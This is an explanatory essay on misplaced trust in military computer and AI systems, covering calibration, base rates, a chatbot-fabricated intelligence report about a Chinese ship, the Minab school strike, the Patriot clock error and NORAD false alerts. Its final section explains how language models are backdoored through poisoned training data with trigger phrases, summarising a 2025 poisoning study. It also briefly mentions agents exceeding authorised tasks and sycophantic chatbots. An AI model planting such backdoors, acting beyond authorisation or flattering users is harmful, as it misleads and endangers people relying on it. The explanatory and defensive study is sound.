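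Confidence scores are *calibrated* when they match accuracy, so that about 90 per cent of the labels given with 90 per cent confidence are correct. Engineers can measure the match on test images and rescale the scores to improve it. But the correction is reliable only in conditions similar to those of the test. When conditions shift, accuracy can fall sharply while confidence stays high.

An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program is an early military example. Major General Daniel Simpson described it in 2021, in remarks that Patrick Tucker reported in Defense One that December. The developers had trained the program on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was right perhaps 25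 per cent of the time but that its stated confidence was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm. His figures are spoken estimates, not published test results, so they are better evidence that the program was overconfident than of how overconfident it was.

A gap that large would seriously mislead an operator who trusted the scores. As before, following the system is the better habit when *D*/*M* (the harm from disregarding a right output over the harm from following a wrong one) is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. That threshold is 1/9 if the system is right 90 per cent of the time and 3 if it is right 25 per cent. Suppose that attacking the wrong object is as bad as leaving a real launcher alone, so that *D*/*M* is 1. An operator who believes the system is right 90 per cent of the time will attack, but if it is right only 25 per cent of the time, three in four of those attacks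 will hit the wrong object.

Small Wars Journal recommends that displays show the margin of error for the model's confidence, for example "92 per cent, give or take 15", and the date when someone last checked the training data against current conditions. The date would probably help more, because engineers would have to estimate the margin from earlier tests, so it would be wrong too after a large change in conditions.

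Some recognisers now work where no operator can question them. Thorne reports in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust* that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in August 2026 that its forces were using more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets. Software of this kind lets a drone lock onto a target and finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator. If the software confidently mislabels a target at that stage, the operator cannot stop the attack.

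### Why a good detector looks broken

An operator can lose trust in a detector even when it performs as its makers promised. Suppose 1 vehicle in 100 is hostile, and a detector finds 90 per cent of hostile vehicles but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 vehicles.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostile** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
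| **Not hostile** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 per cent, are correct. Harmless vehicles are so much more common than hostile ones that the 5 per cent of them that trigger alarms far outnumber the 90 per cent of hostile vehicles that do.

The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, gives the share of alarms that are right as *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Here *s* is the share of hostile vehicles that the detector finds, *f* is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, and *b* is the *base rate*, the share of all vehicles that are hostile. The formula explains how a detector can pass its trials and then give mostly false alarms in the field. If half the vehicles on the test range are hostile, *b* is 0.5 and about 95 per cent of the alarms are right. On a road where *b* is 0.01, only 15 per cent of the same detector's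 alarms are right, even though *s* and *f* have not changed. An operator who trained on the test range could easily conclude that the detector had broken since then.

The manufacturer and the operator are both correct, but they are counting different things. The manufacturer counts all 10,000 vehicles, and the detector is right about 9,495 of them, or 95 per cent, although a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99 per cent. The operator sees only the alarms, most of which are for farm trucks. The 9,405 harmless vehicles that the detector correctly ignored never appear on the screen, and the operator does not see that only about 1 in 1,000 unflagged vehicles is hostile. False alarms on this scale tend to wear down trust, sometimes justifiably.

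Real battlefields can be much more lopsided. In the first 30 days of combat in Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Brookings reports that a Defense Science Board task force put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. The Patriot used hand-written rules rather than a trained model, but the same arithmetic applies. At that ratio, only about 1 in 220 alarms from a detector with the 90 and 5 per cent rates above would be correct.

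Improving such a detector mostly means reducing its false alarms. Engineers would have to cut *f* from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent for half its alarms to be right when 1 vehicle in 100 is hostile. Finding every hostile vehicle would raise the share of correct alarms only from 15 to 17 per cent. Another option is to count an alarm only if a second detector also raises one. If the second detector has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, about 77 per cent of the joint alarms are right, though the pair finds only 81 per cent of the hostile vehicles. But two copies of one model make the same mistakes when given the same image, so the second copy adds nothing.

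### Fluent false statements

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Developers then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers. Both steps reward text that resembles a good answer, and such text is often, but not always, true. Users call the false statements *hallucinations*. Their grammar and tone are usually as good as a correct answer's.

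Thorne, who lectures in computing at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argues that developers build these models to produce an answer rather than to say "I don't know". Scoring rules could encourage this. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability *q* of being right earns *q* points on average, so it scores better than admitting ignorance whenever *q* is above zero. If each wrong answer loses *k* points instead, guessing scores better only when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 90 per cent when *k* is 9. Developers who train a model to do well on the first kind of test will tend to get a model that guesses.

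Chatbots usually give no confidence figure, so users have to judge an answer's reliability from its wording. In one experiment by Thorne and his colleagues, non-specialists could not tell a chatbot's convincing but wrong physics answers from real expertise. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research in which users of language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". In a Princeton paper from the same winter, chatbots that tended to agree with their users gave them a false sense of confidence. Both studies concern chatbot users in general, so they are only indirect evidence about trained intelligence analysts.

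Agents built on language models can fail in a further way, by taking actions that go beyond the task their users authorised.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to act on it. The report was false, and an analyst had used AI to produce it, as the CNN journalists Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that September. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives the sequence that CNN's sources described:

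1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied information about the ship's manifest.
2. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot to examine the intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
4. Military officials treated the report as ordinary intelligence and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and aircraft were in the air.
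5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called the operation off.

All of this comes from anonymous sources who spoke to one news organisation, CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii answered its questions. Two retellings give the same main sequence of events but differ in small ways. For example, Hindustan Times attributes the account of the boarding party to two sources, while Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes it to four.

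If the account is right, the case was a near miss and a failure in the broad sense, because the analyst needed a correct identification and did not get one. It is hard to say whether it was also a malfunction, because a general-purpose chatbot may have no specification that covers reading ships' manifests.

The formatting step may have done as much damage as the hallucination, even though the AI gave the analyst the properly formatted report he or she wanted. As Ynetnews points out, military decision-makers are used to treating documents in that format as reliable. They did not know they were depending on a chatbot, so they could not decide how far to trust it. Instead, they gave the report the trust that human analysts had earned with earlier reports in the same format.

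The analyst should also have been suspicious because very few cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. If 1 in 10,000 did, and a chatbot flagged 90 per cent of those ships and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others, fewer than 1 in 500 flagged ships would be carrying such parts. Nobody knows the real rates. With a base rate that low, however, a flag from even a fairly good tool justifies checking the cargo but not yet boarding the ship.

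Thorne takes the case as evidence that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, because people were involved throughout and passed the error along. The analyst and the first readers did pass it along, but human review also caught it, although very late, before anyone boarded the ship. The published accounts do not explain what prompted the closer look, so it is unclear whether the military has a routine check that works or was lucky that somebody was curious.

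One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, and some officials complained of pressure to produce intelligence faster. Analysts and officials said that no single set of guidelines governs the use of these tools. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for giving advanced AI to about three million military and civilian personnel, so even a low rate of undetected hallucinations could produce many false reports.

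### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. AI helped plan the air campaign, and some commentators blamed it for the strike. Investigations have not established that a model selected the school or mislabelled it.

Reports differ on the death toll. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites Bloomberg's figure of 123 children, from its reporting on the Pentagon's internal investigation, and a UN-backed fact-finding mission's count of more than 150 people. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 reports about 180 dead, most of them pupils, and attributes a count of 168 children to the UN.

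The accounts agree that the central problem was outdated information. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. NDTV reports that commercial satellite images showed walls separating the two by 2017, and a football pitch and painted play markings in 2018. American analysts noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility. According to Air Force Times, sources familiar with the preliminary findings had already told CNN in March that US Central Command used outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, which showed a playground about eight years before the strike.

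The AI system involved was the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and can suggest and rank targets. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not flag the school. The officials also blamed cuts in civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise the targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

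Some reports go further than these findings. ČT24 describes the strike as a fatal error by the machine, which supposedly still counted the school as part of the base. But *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (Zee News) notes that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or independently decided to attack. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN) reports that AI tools, including Anthropic's language model Claude, flagged potential targets for commanders during the war, but this describes the campaign in general and does not show how the school got on the target list.

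Albergotti (2026) gave the opposite account in March, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, thought the compound had probably come from a target list people had compiled over decades. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and this one was fixed and already known. Albergotti adds that AI might have prevented the strike, since computer-vision software can compare old and new satellite images for changes. Reviewers could have requested such a comparison if they noticed an anomaly, but nobody has established whether they did.

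The two explanations conflict less than Albergotti's headline suggests. People failed to update the database, and others later assumed that Maven would catch such lapses. If the officials who spoke to Bloomberg are right, staff overtrusted Maven by relying on it for a check that it did not perform. If reviewers also neglected a tool that would have revealed the new walls, the strike involved disuse of one AI function and misuse of another.

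Whether Maven failed depends on how failure is defined. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Under this narrow definition, the company may well be right. Under a broader one, Maven failed because users needed a warning about stale intelligence and it did not give one. After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, much as the Navy's investigators asked for a better altitude display after the Vincennes shootdown. It is unclear whether anyone had told the staff at Central Command that Maven lacked these checks. If nobody had, much of the blame for the staff's overtrust belongs to those who supplied the system and trained them on it.

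Jack Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that he told the LA Times a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, even if it relies on software. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. A command short of these specialists has more reason to rely on software and is less able to check it.

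### Design defects, or a class of their own?

There is a good case for treating the errors of trained models as design defects. People choose the training data, the objective and the tests, and every copy of the model has the resulting flaw. This view fits Simpson's explanation of the Air Force test, in which people trained the program on one viewing angle and then used it at another. Classifying the errors this way also keeps responsibility with those who can reduce them. Developers can collect better data, and a commander can forbid using a model in conditions where nobody has tested it. If these errors had their own class, a manufacturer might present them as a natural hazard of AI for which nobody is to blame.

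One reason to treat these failures as a separate class is that the flaws behind them are hard to find. Once engineers know that one display lacks an altitude trend, they can check other displays for the same flaw, but nobody can inspect the millions of numbers inside a recogniser and list the scenes it will get wrong. A model can also become less trustworthy without being changed, as the world comes to differ from its training data. A language model may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, so repeating the test may not reproduce the failure.

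The changing world is the weakest of these reasons, because it affects older systems too. The Army sent the Patriot to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks, and its rules were poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The difficulty of inspecting learned models is a stronger reason. Brookings quotes Holland Michel's call for a finer scheme to separate "known unknown" data problems from "unknown unknown" ones. Developers who know that their images contain no snow can warn users about it, but they cannot warn users about a problem they have not noticed, such as every tank in the images standing in mud.

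"Design defect" seems the better label for assigning responsibility, but it is less helpful for deciding how far to trust a system after a failure. With an ordinary design defect, engineers can usually work out which conditions trigger the flaw, so operators know when to doubt the system. With a trained model, those conditions may remain unknown even after a thorough investigation. Small Wars Journal warns that one misclassification would recur on every node running the same model, which gives other units reason to doubt it too. The same is true of hand-written software. With a trained model, however, a crew that has seen its recogniser mislabel trucks in snow still does not know whether to doubt it in fog. Someone would have to test the model in fog, and the crew probably has neither the labelled images nor the time.

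## Coding errors and manufacturing faults

Investigators can often trace an ordinary software or hardware fault to a particular instruction or part, which is seldom possible with a trained model. They also need to know how many other machines share the fault. A coding error is present in every copy of the program and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, while a manufacturing fault is confined to one unit or batch and may cause failures unpredictably.

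### One machine or the whole fleet

Suppose a surveillance drone crashes on a hot afternoon. If a coding error caused the crash, engineers can reproduce the failure by running the same software in another drone or a simulator under the same heat and flight path. They can then correct the program once and copy the correction to every drone. A replacement drone would not help, because it would run the same code. If a cracked solder joint caused the crash, a second drone will probably fly the same route safely, so the engineers have to examine the wreck. They then replace the part and inspect other drones from the same batch. New software cannot repair the joint, but it may detect the lost signal and warn the operator.

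Coding errors and manufacturing faults can sometimes be mistaken for each other. A coding error can look random if only a rare coincidence triggers it, such as two messages arriving in the same thousandth of a second. A batch of weak joints may all crack in the same heat, and the failures can then look like a coding error.

A second crash can help investigators tell a coding error from a manufacturing fault. Suppose a coding error would make any drone of this type crash on 1 in 10 hot flights, while a drone from a sound batch without the error crashes on 1 in 1,000. After the first crash, investigators put the odds of a coding error at 1 to 4. If a drone from a different, sound batch crashes on its next hot flight, that crash is 100 times as likely with a coding error as without one, so the odds rise to 25 to 1.

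Commanders usually have to decide whether to ground a fleet before anyone knows the cause of a crash. In 2018 a drone that the defence contractor PAE ISR was testing in eastern Oregon crashed and burned. KLCC (2018) reported that the company stopped its test flights until the investigation was complete, which its marketing director called standard procedure. Other operators at the range could keep flying. Stopping only the company's flights was reasonable, since its other drones might have had the same fault and other makers' drones probably did not.

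A pause does fairly little harm to a test programme, but an air-defence unit that switches off its missile batteries exposes the people it protects. A narrower restriction, such as a ban on flights above 35 degrees, keeps most of the system's benefit, but commanders can set one only if they know what triggers the failure. In 1991 the US Army knew what triggered a fault in its Patriot batteries but did not tell the crews enough to act on it.

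### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that 97 others were wounded. The Patriot computer of Alpha Battery, which was guarding Dhahran's air base, was running but searching in the wrong place, although the article relayed a report that a computer failure had "paralyzed" the system. The computer used hand-written rules and no AI in today's sense.

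The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked the Army's explanation against the program's own instructions. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes the tracking process, which worked roughly as follows:

1. The radar searches its whole beam and detects an object that could be a Scud.
2. From the object's speed and the time of the last detection, the computer predicts where the object will appear next. It marks out an area there called the *range gate*.
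3. The radar looks again, and the computer processes only what it finds inside the gate.
4. If the object is there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and goes on tracking it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer loses the missile and the battery does not fire.

The battery's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on, and stored the count as a whole number. For the prediction, the computer had to convert that count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary it is 0.000110011001100…, with the pattern repeating forever. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 bits.

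The errors that GAO lists match a value of one tenth cut off after 23 binary places, which is too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second, and 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 is about 0.343 seconds. GAO's table shows how the error grew:

| Hours of running | Seconds of running | Error in time (seconds) | Approximate shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
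| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3,600 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 28,800 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 72,000 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 172,800 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 259,200 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 360,000 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After a battery had run for about 20 hours, the target was outside its gate. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times as far as the system could tolerate. The distances in the table imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but elsewhere GAO gives 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,700 metres per second. At the lower speed, the gate would have shifted about 575 metres after 100 hours, still far too much for the battery to track the missile.

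GAO's account does not explain why the table applies the whole error that had built up since the crew switched the system on. The prediction depends on the short interval between two detections of the missile, and a clock this slightly slow should lose almost no time in a few seconds. The program presumably compared a converted time with another time that did not have the same error.

The Army could have worked out the 20-hour limit before the attack. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama learned from them that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours. Officials there knew that the system lost a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. Since the shift grows in proportion to running time, the limit is 8 × 50/20, or 20 hours. The officials did not calculate this limit. They assumed that the Israeli experience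 was unusual and that other crews did not run their batteries for 8 hours at a stretch.

They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that a software change was coming, but they did not specify how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

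Crews could have avoided the failure without the new software by restarting the system, which reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting every 8 hours would have put Alpha Battery out of action for at most 18 minutes in 100 hours.

### Coding error, design assumption or late delivery?

GAO called the cause a "software problem", and the evidence for a coding error is good. The flaw was in the program's arithmetic, and it appeared in Israeli batteries as well as at Dhahran. Programmers fixed it without changing the hardware. GAO also noted that software could compensate for the limits of a 24-bit register.

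One could also blame a design assumption. The Patriot's designers expected it to fight in Europe against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid being found. After 4 hours, the clock error would have moved the gate for such an aircraft by about 9 metres. The approximation that caused this error may have been reasonable on a computer of 1970s design, but it became dangerous when the Army left batteries running for days against much faster targets. The Patriot certainly failed, but if the specification called for only a few hours of running, it may not have malfunctioned in the strict sense.

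Others might say that the real failure was in delivery. By the day of the attack, the Army had known about the shift for two weeks and had had a correction for nine days. A rule to restart the system every few hours would not have needed delivery by aircraft, because it would have fitted in the message of 21 February.

These explanations are compatible. "Coding error" is the best name for the fault, because the program did not look where the missile would be, as its designers intended. The assumption about running time explains why the error had done no harm before. The late software and the vague message explain why a fault the Army already knew about still killed 28 people.

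The vagueness of the message matters most for trust. A Patriot that could track a Scud in its fifth hour of operation could no longer do so by its twenty-fifth, but nothing GAO describes would have shown a crew the difference. Crews who trusted their batteries equally at both times were overtrusting them in the later hours, and the people who could have told them how long a battery could safely run had not worked it out. American commanders had also turned down data recorders like the ones the Israelis used, fearing that a recorder might unexpectedly shut the system down. That fear may have been reasonable, but the tracking error was a worse problem, and recorders would have given them the best evidence of it.

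### Test data in a live warning system, 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together, watches for missile attacks. In 1979 its computers in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, processed data from satellites and radars and sent warnings to other command posts. They ran conventional programs, not AI in today's sense.

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense. In his account, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone of 250 Soviet missiles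 and then of 2,200. He was about to ring the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches.

After Pentagon briefings, newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The Archive calls this a distortion, because the attack data came from software that NORAD was using to test its computers. General James Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force's chief of staff after four months of tests that investigators could not replicate the "precise mode of failure". He left open whether a person, a computer or both had made the error.

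Nobody can confidently call this false warning a coding error or a manufacturing fault without a repeatable failure or a broken part. But the test could cause it only because testing shared equipment with the live system, which was a design defect regardless of how the data crossed over. NORAD had seen the risk, and its officers told Senator Gary Hart that they had asked for a separate computer for testing but that the request had failed for lack of funds.

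After the false warning, money was available for a separate test facility outside the mountain. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) puts the facility's cost at $16 million. Because programmers no longer tested software on the live system, GAO judged that this kind of false alert should not recur.

### A 46-cent chip, 1980

The next false warnings, in May and June 1980, came from a faulty chip in a small computer that prepared messages for NORAD. NORAD sent these messages constantly to the other command posts so that the posts could check their connections. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so a report of 000 missiles could become 002 or 200.

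Defense Secretary Harold Brown described three incidents to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody took action. On 3 June it showed 2 missiles and then 200, and in less than two minutes the command ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Some minutes later the Pentagon's display also began showing 200 missiles, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted about half an hour. On 6 June false missiles appeared again, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

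The officers on duty soon concluded that the warnings were false. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators, give their reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack.
- Different command posts were seeing different numbers.

NORAD's own screens had shown no missiles because their data bypassed the faulty chip. The computers that analysed the sensor data had worked correctly, but the chip corrupted the results as they were sent out.

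Finding the chip was harder. After 3 June, programmers installed a change meant to catch a repeat of the error. NORAD then ran its system in the same configuration as before to see whether the error would return. It returned on 6 June, and the new software did not catch it in time. NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This was a good choice while the cause was uncertain, because an identical spare would have protected NORAD against a bad chip but would have run the same code, including any errors in it.

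Engineers from Ford Aerospace eventually named the chip as the cause, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as a contributing factor. Yet Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The US Pacific Command wrote in a history, since published by the National Security Archive, that the circuit "simply wore out". If so, it was a hardware fault in one unit but perhaps not a manufacturing fault, since a well-made part can also wear out. After a failure from wear, investigators have a different set of machines to inspect, those with parts of the same age.

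The 46-cent chip, whose price newspapers liked to mention, was only part of the explanation. Chips eventually fail in any large computer system, and GAO blamed the false warnings on faulty procedures and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the Archive summarises, argues that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes because they were reluctant to admit organisational failings. The message format supports his argument, because its designers had made "the line is working" differ from "200 missiles are coming" by a single digit. One small hardware fault was therefore enough to cause a false warning that led crews to start bomber engines.

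The changes that followed dealt with the checking of warnings as well as the chip. As Hart and Goldwater, GAO and the Pacific Command's history describe them, the main ones were these:

- New programs followed each message through its preparation to make sure that what went out matched what had gone in.
- NORAD gained a display of what it was sending to other command posts, which it had never been able to see before. An alarm sounded there if the system sent a message reporting attacking missiles, and NORAD's commander in chief now had to release outgoing warnings.
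- The messages that tested the lines no longer looked like attack warnings.
- The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Under most conditions, he now had to compare NORAD's figures with data that came directly from the sensors.
- The Joint Chiefs of Staff directed commanders not to move forces or raise their readiness on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat.

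Together these rules made reliance more specific, in Lee and See's sense. Officers could keep using NORAD's calculations without acting on them alone. Following the rules took time, however, and officers might have had very little if submarines fired missiles from near the coast. Hart and Goldwater defended the decision to start the bombers' engines as prudent, since crews could shut them down again and planes on the ground might have had only minutes to escape.

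Brown told Carter that the new incidents further weakened his confidence in the computers because, unlike the false alert of 1979, they could not be traced to improper test procedures. He also wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not lead anyone to ignore a real one. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that computer or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of such incidents before June 1980. GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, noted that false events were still occurring.

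### The fire during a counter-drone test

A recent hardware accident is much less well documented. In August 2025 an interceptor drone made by Anduril crashed during a test and started a 22-acre fire. Anduril is an American company that sells drones and the software to control them. The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025) first reported the accident. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* places the fire in Oregon, but Sherwood News' *WSJ* places it at an airport in California.

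Anduril acknowledged that its products fail, writing, "We do fail… a lot." It described its method as "moving fast, testing constantly, failing often" and then refining the work, and accepted that this made its critics' job easier. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, was less conciliatory. According to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ "We fail a lot" hit piece* (2025), he called the example absurd because the fire had covered 0.0002 per cent of the test site, and said that Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base, has more than 200 fires a year.

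Luckey's percentage implies a site of about 11 million acres. He was presumably counting an entire flight-test range, perhaps the one around Pendleton, Oregon, which KLCC reports covers more than 14,000 square miles of mostly farmland and forest. The figure is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the fire was huge, but the area burned doesn't explain why the drone crashed or help predict whether another will crash.

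The company's broader defence has some merit. Tests exist to reveal faults before soldiers depend on a system, and a maker that never reported a failed test would deserve suspicion. But the defence holds only if the company finds and corrects the cause of each failure. The reported facts do not establish why this drone crashed, and a bad motor, a coding error and a design defect are all possible. Anduril's interceptors were not out of use for long, since Air Force Materiel Command's *Falcon Peak* shows one of its Anvil interceptors flying at a military demonstration in Florida on 17 September.

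Reports of other Anduril failures that year give slightly more evidence about their causes. The Daily Upside attributes engine damage on an unmanned jet to a mechanical problem. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes an Altius drone that fell 8,000 feet to the ground in an Air Force test and another that spiralled to earth in a separate test soon afterwards. Two crashes of one model so close together suggest a shared fault more strongly than a single fire does, although a defective production batch could explain them as well as a coding error could.

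The drones may well use AI, but nothing in the reported facts connects it with the crash. Even so, some readers will have come away believing that the AI failed. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an AI-generated summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists the fire among malfunctions of "AI-driven drones and autonomous weapons".

### How bad hardware makes a sound model look wrong

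An operator can easily blame the software for a fault elsewhere in the system, because the result also depends on the parts that supply the model's data and act on its output. The U.S. Marine Corps describes the Anvil as a small drone that tracks other drones autonomously and intercepts them on an operator's command, using track data from several kinds of sensor. If a technician mounts one of the radars so that it points 1 degree too far to the left, a drone 2 kilometres away will appear about 35 metres from its true position. If the other sensors do not correct the error, the interceptor may fly to the wrong place even though its software is working correctly.

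Camera faults can be harder to notice. If the cooling unit in a thermal camera begins to fail, the picture becomes noisier. A recogniser trained on clean pictures may then mislabel a truck, and its confidence score may stay high. This is distribution shift confined to one vehicle, so the same model will work well in the vehicle next to it. A damaged circuit, like the one at NORAD, can also change a model's correct answer before it reaches the screen.

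In each of these cases the operator sees a wrong label or a missed target, just as if the model were at fault, and may stop trusting every copy of the model because of one bad camera. Conversely, a maintenance crew may keep replacing cameras while a flaw in the model continues to cause errors throughout the fleet.

To tell a hardware fault from a flaw in the model, engineers can record what the suspect vehicle's camera saw and run the recording through the same version of the model on a vehicle known to work. If the error disappears, the suspect vehicle's computer or display is probably faulty. If the error remains, they point a working camera at the same scene. If the model then labels the scene correctly, that suggests the first camera was faulty. Another wrong label suggests a flaw in the model, which every copy will share.

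The method requires a recording, and Alpha Battery had no recorder. It also takes time that an operator in action does not have. The duty officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon did not need it in June 1980 because their display boards showed the sensors' own reports alongside NORAD's missile count. They could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, so they doubted the count without having to doubt the sensors. An analyst who sees only a box marked "tank" has no second reading to compare it with.

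## Deliberate interference by an enemy

An enemy can make a system fail when it will do the most harm, whereas a circuit that wears out fails at random. The enemy can sometimes also make the failure look like the result of a worn circuit. An insider with a password can do much the same damage. Malicious interference takes at least five forms, which differ in what they change and in how much of the change an operator can see.

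| Form | What it changes | When it takes effect | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The training data, and through them the model's internal numbers | Perhaps years later, often only when a particular trigger appears | Normal behaviour, then what looks like the model's own mistake |
| Misleading input | The scene or text that the model receives | At once, while the input is present | A confident wrong label, or a fluent but distorted summary |
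| Supply-chain tampering | A part, program or update before delivery | On delivery, or when the hidden change becomes active | A new system that passes its acceptance tests, and perhaps an odd failure later |
| Software intrusion | Programs, settings or stored data in a system already in service | When the intruder chooses | Possibly nothing, or missing and altered data |
| Jamming or spoofing | The signals that reach a receiver | While the enemy transmits within range | Under jamming, a lost signal; under spoofing, a believable false position |

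These forms overlap. Poisoned images from a labelling contractor, for example, are also a form of supply-chain tampering. The distinctions matter most for recovery. A jammed receiver usually works again once it leaves the jammer's range. After an intrusion, administrators have to remove the altered software and find out how the intruder got in. Developers may have to retrain a poisoned model and replace every copy of it.

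### Corrupted training data

Anyone can publish a web page that may end up in a language model's training text. An attacker can use such pages to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model works normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They gave the larger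 models proportionally more clean text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

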